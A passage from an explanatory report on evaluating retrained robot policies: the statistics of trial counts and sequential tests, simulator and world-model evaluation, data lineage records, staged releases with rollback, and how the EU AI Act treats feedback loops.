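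The last test repeats tasks that the old version could do, to catch forgetting. Training on new data changes the network weights that older skills depend on, so a policy can lose a skill that the new data rarely exercises. Both versions need to attempt the tasks afresh, even if the old version has already succeeded at them. If the old version succeeds at 90% of tube picks, it would fail about ten of 100 previously successful picks on a second try. Retesting only the new version would therefore make it look worse than the old one even if they were equally good.

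### How many trials it takes

The phone-packaging policy from the 96-robot experiment succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts, or 98.3%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with such a result. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 118 successes in 120 trials, the interval is (0.9833 + 0.0160 ± 0.0279) / 1.032, or 94.1% to 99.5%. The true failure rate could be from about one attempt in 200 to one in 17.

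Comparing two good policies takes far more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. For 98% and 99%, n is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300. At two and a half minutes per attempt, testing both versions would keep one robot busy for about eight days without a break. A depot arm that makes 2,000 picks a day could do the same number in just over two days of ordinary work.

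Larger differences can be hard to confirm too. Snyder and colleagues had two pretrained models place a carrot on a plate. One succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts and the other in 76. They could not determine which model was better with any of the statistical methods they tried. They estimate that doing so would take about 500 trials per model, which is close to the formula's 490 and, they note, about ten times the usual number.

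These figures assume that the trials are independent. Ten attempts from each of 12 starting positions give less information than 120 attempts from different positions, because a policy often succeeds every time or fails every time from the same start.

### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

With an ordinary statistical test, it is a mistake to check the results as they come in and stop once one version is clearly ahead. Checking ten times at equal intervals raises the risk of finding a difference when there is none from 5% to about 19%, because each check is another opportunity for a convincing gap to appear by chance.

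Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one called N-SCORE. It starts with an evidence score of X = 1 and updates it after each pair of trials, one with each version:

X ← X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)).

Here r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old versions on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ sets how much each pair counts. If X reaches 1/0.05 = 20, the engineers stop testing and conclude that the new version is better.

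Suppose ξ is 0.5. When only the new version succeeds, X grows by half, and when only the old version succeeds, X halves. When both succeed or both fail, X stays the same. If the new version won eight times with no losses, X would reach about 26 and the test would end. If the new version is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The full method adjusts ξ using earlier results.

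Sequential tests can require far fewer trials than a fixed plan. In one comparison covering five simulated tasks, the fixed plan required 2,000 trials, a sequential test that counted only success or failure needed 1,280, and N-SCORE with partial credit for completed steps needed 598. On real robots, the counts were 500, 376 and 286. A few of the task comparisons ended without a decision.

Partial credit, however, can raise a policy's score without more completed picks. This would happen if a new version lifted packages more often but still dropped them before delivery. Sequential testing also saves few trials when two policies are nearly equal. Even with the best fixed value of ξ, distinguishing a 98% success rate from 99% would take about 1,800 pairs on average.

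### Testing in simulators and learned world models

Simulated trials cost less than real ones and don't damage packages. Engineers can run them in a conventional physics simulator or in a learned world model, which predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions.

Jain and colleagues build a simulated copy of a real scene from a video of two to five minutes, with less than 20 minutes of human work. Across six scenes, the correlation between policies' simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest was 0.81. On an older simulated benchmark, nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some worked well on a real robot and others badly.

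The policies needed brief extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes before the simulator could rank them accurately. The tested policy therefore differs slightly from the one engineers would deploy. Jain and colleagues do not consider the method a full replacement for real trials. Soft objects and complex contact remain difficult to simulate, which is a serious limitation when testing robots that use suction cups or handle soft bags.

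Some learned world models show even higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 across eight policies, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877 across a varied set. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six, but its world model replays a fixed sequence of actions from each policy. The policy never reacts to the generated images, so this is a weaker test of how the policy and world model would work together.

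A world model's predictions can correlate strongly with real success rates and still be far from them. If three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time on real robots, and a world model predicts 60%, 75% and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the model overrates every policy and halves the differences between them. Overrating seems to be common. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than in reality, and in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the simulator than on real robots. Shortcuts that save computation can also change the result. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models ranked two policies in the wrong order when generating images in only two steps.

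*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most discouraging evidence. It compared seven world models with a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality, on 20 two-armed tasks. Within each task, it correlated the success rates that each world model predicted for five policies with their success rates in the simulator. The best world model's correlation averaged 0.597, and two models' averages were negative. Running the simulator a second time gave 0.942. *RoboWorld* reported a much better result, perhaps partly because it correlated overall scores, and averaging over many tasks smooths out errors on individual ones.

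Zhang and colleagues also found 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world models predicted too small a change. For example, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

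Swap tests are meant to detect this kind of sudden change. A company could therefore use a world model to discard clearly weak versions, but it should run swap tests on real robots, or in a conventional simulator that it has checked against them.

### Tracing a fault to its data

Suppose a new version fails a swap test by pulling ordinary boxes sideways whenever a blue pallet is in view. To find the cause, engineers need to know which episodes they trained it on and why they chose them.

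*RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source system that keeps these records. For every version of a policy, it stores the parent version, the training code's revision, the test results and a "dataset lock", a fixed list of the training episodes. The lock includes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if the record changes. Engineers could compare the new version's lock with its parent's to see which episodes they had added.

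AI agents do most of the reviewing. After each episode, they examine selected images and signals from the robot to judge whether the task succeeded and, if not, where it went wrong. The system then sorts episodes into five classes:

- clean successes
- successes that include a labeled retry or recovery
- successes with unclear evidence
- failures that may be useful for diagnosis or for planning new data collection
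- episodes that are unsafe, corrupted, off-task or too poorly recorded to use.

Failures normally stay out of the main training set. The system checks for safety problems and damaged recordings first, so a final image that appears to show success can't override them. A separate field shows whether an episode may be used for training, because a suitable episode can still need a person to check its labels. If someone changes a decision, the record shows who changed it and on what evidence.

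On 500 episodes from 25 tasks, the system's decisions matched those of experts 96.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for a model that was simply shown the video. The system accepted 2.1% of the episodes that the experts had rejected, while the model accepted 16.0%. The system also sent 74 episodes to people for inspection, and they changed 18 of the decisions.

In a second experiment, the system and human experts each selected 60 of 100 recorded episodes for each of eight tasks. Policies trained on the system's choices succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% for policies trained on the experts' choices. The experiment didn't include a random selection for comparison, so it doesn't show how much careful selection mattered. For every 30 episodes, the system cut human work other than collecting the data from 89.7 minutes to 13.7, while the AI models cost $11.60.

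If the phone-packaging fleet's 9,834 daily episodes needed inspection at the same rate, people would still have to check about 1,450 episodes each day, and the models would cost about $3,800 a day. *RoboLineage* acknowledges that the system has not run on a distributed fleet and that its experiments don't isolate the value of the records. None of the experiments tested whether engineers could trace a fault to the data that caused it.

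A dataset lock only narrows the search to the episodes used in training. Influence scores, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* uses to connect failures with demonstrations, can rank those episodes by their likely contribution to the fault. Engineers can then retrain without the top-ranked episodes and repeat the test. If the arm stops pulling boxes sideways, they have good evidence that those episodes caused the fault.

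### Releasing a version in stages

Some faults appear only in normal operation, so testing has to continue during the release. A trial in shadow mode, where the new model runs without controlling the robot, can expose crashes, slow responses and odd choices without risk to packages, but it can't show whether a different grip would have held.

A limited live trial can show whether a retraining round helped. Amazon used one to compare its learned ranking with a hand-written rule. Where possible, engineers should assign picks to the old and retrained versions at random. Otherwise, a version that happens to work the easier shift may look better than it is.

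A staged release starts with a few robots and adds more as results come in, so a new fault affects fewer robots. But each stage has to last long enough for the fault to appear. The first school-bus violation that Waymo identified happened about a month after its faulty software release. A stage in which cars encounter few stopped school buses is a poor test of how they behave around them.

Restoring the previous version, or rolling back, can be much faster than developing a fix. It requires engineers to keep the old policy with the software and calibration it needs, and to decide beforehand what result will trigger a rollback. For example, they could run a sequential test of whether the new version is worse, and roll back once there is enough evidence that it is. *RoboLineage* gives each tested version a ticket that recommends deploying it, holding it, rolling back or collecting more data.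 The ticket also identifies the version to restore, but people carry out the rollback.

Rolling back the policy doesn't remove the faulty version's episodes from the log. Engineers should therefore record which version controlled the robot in each episode, so that they can keep the faulty version's actions out of the next training set.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, defined as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

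The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed this and the other main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that certain EU safety laws cover. Picking packages is not a listed use, so the rule would apply to the depots' arms only through product-safety law, if at all.

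It is also unclear whether Article 15(4) covers periodic offline retraining, because the Act doesn't define "continue to learn". Its introductory recitals describe adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. On that reading, the rule applies to systems that update themselves and may not cover a policy that stays fixed between releases.

Article 10(2)(f) would still apply to offline retraining of a high-risk system. It requires developers to examine training data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or rights, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A fleet's own logs fit that description. If the changes amount to a substantial modification, the retrained version may also need a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
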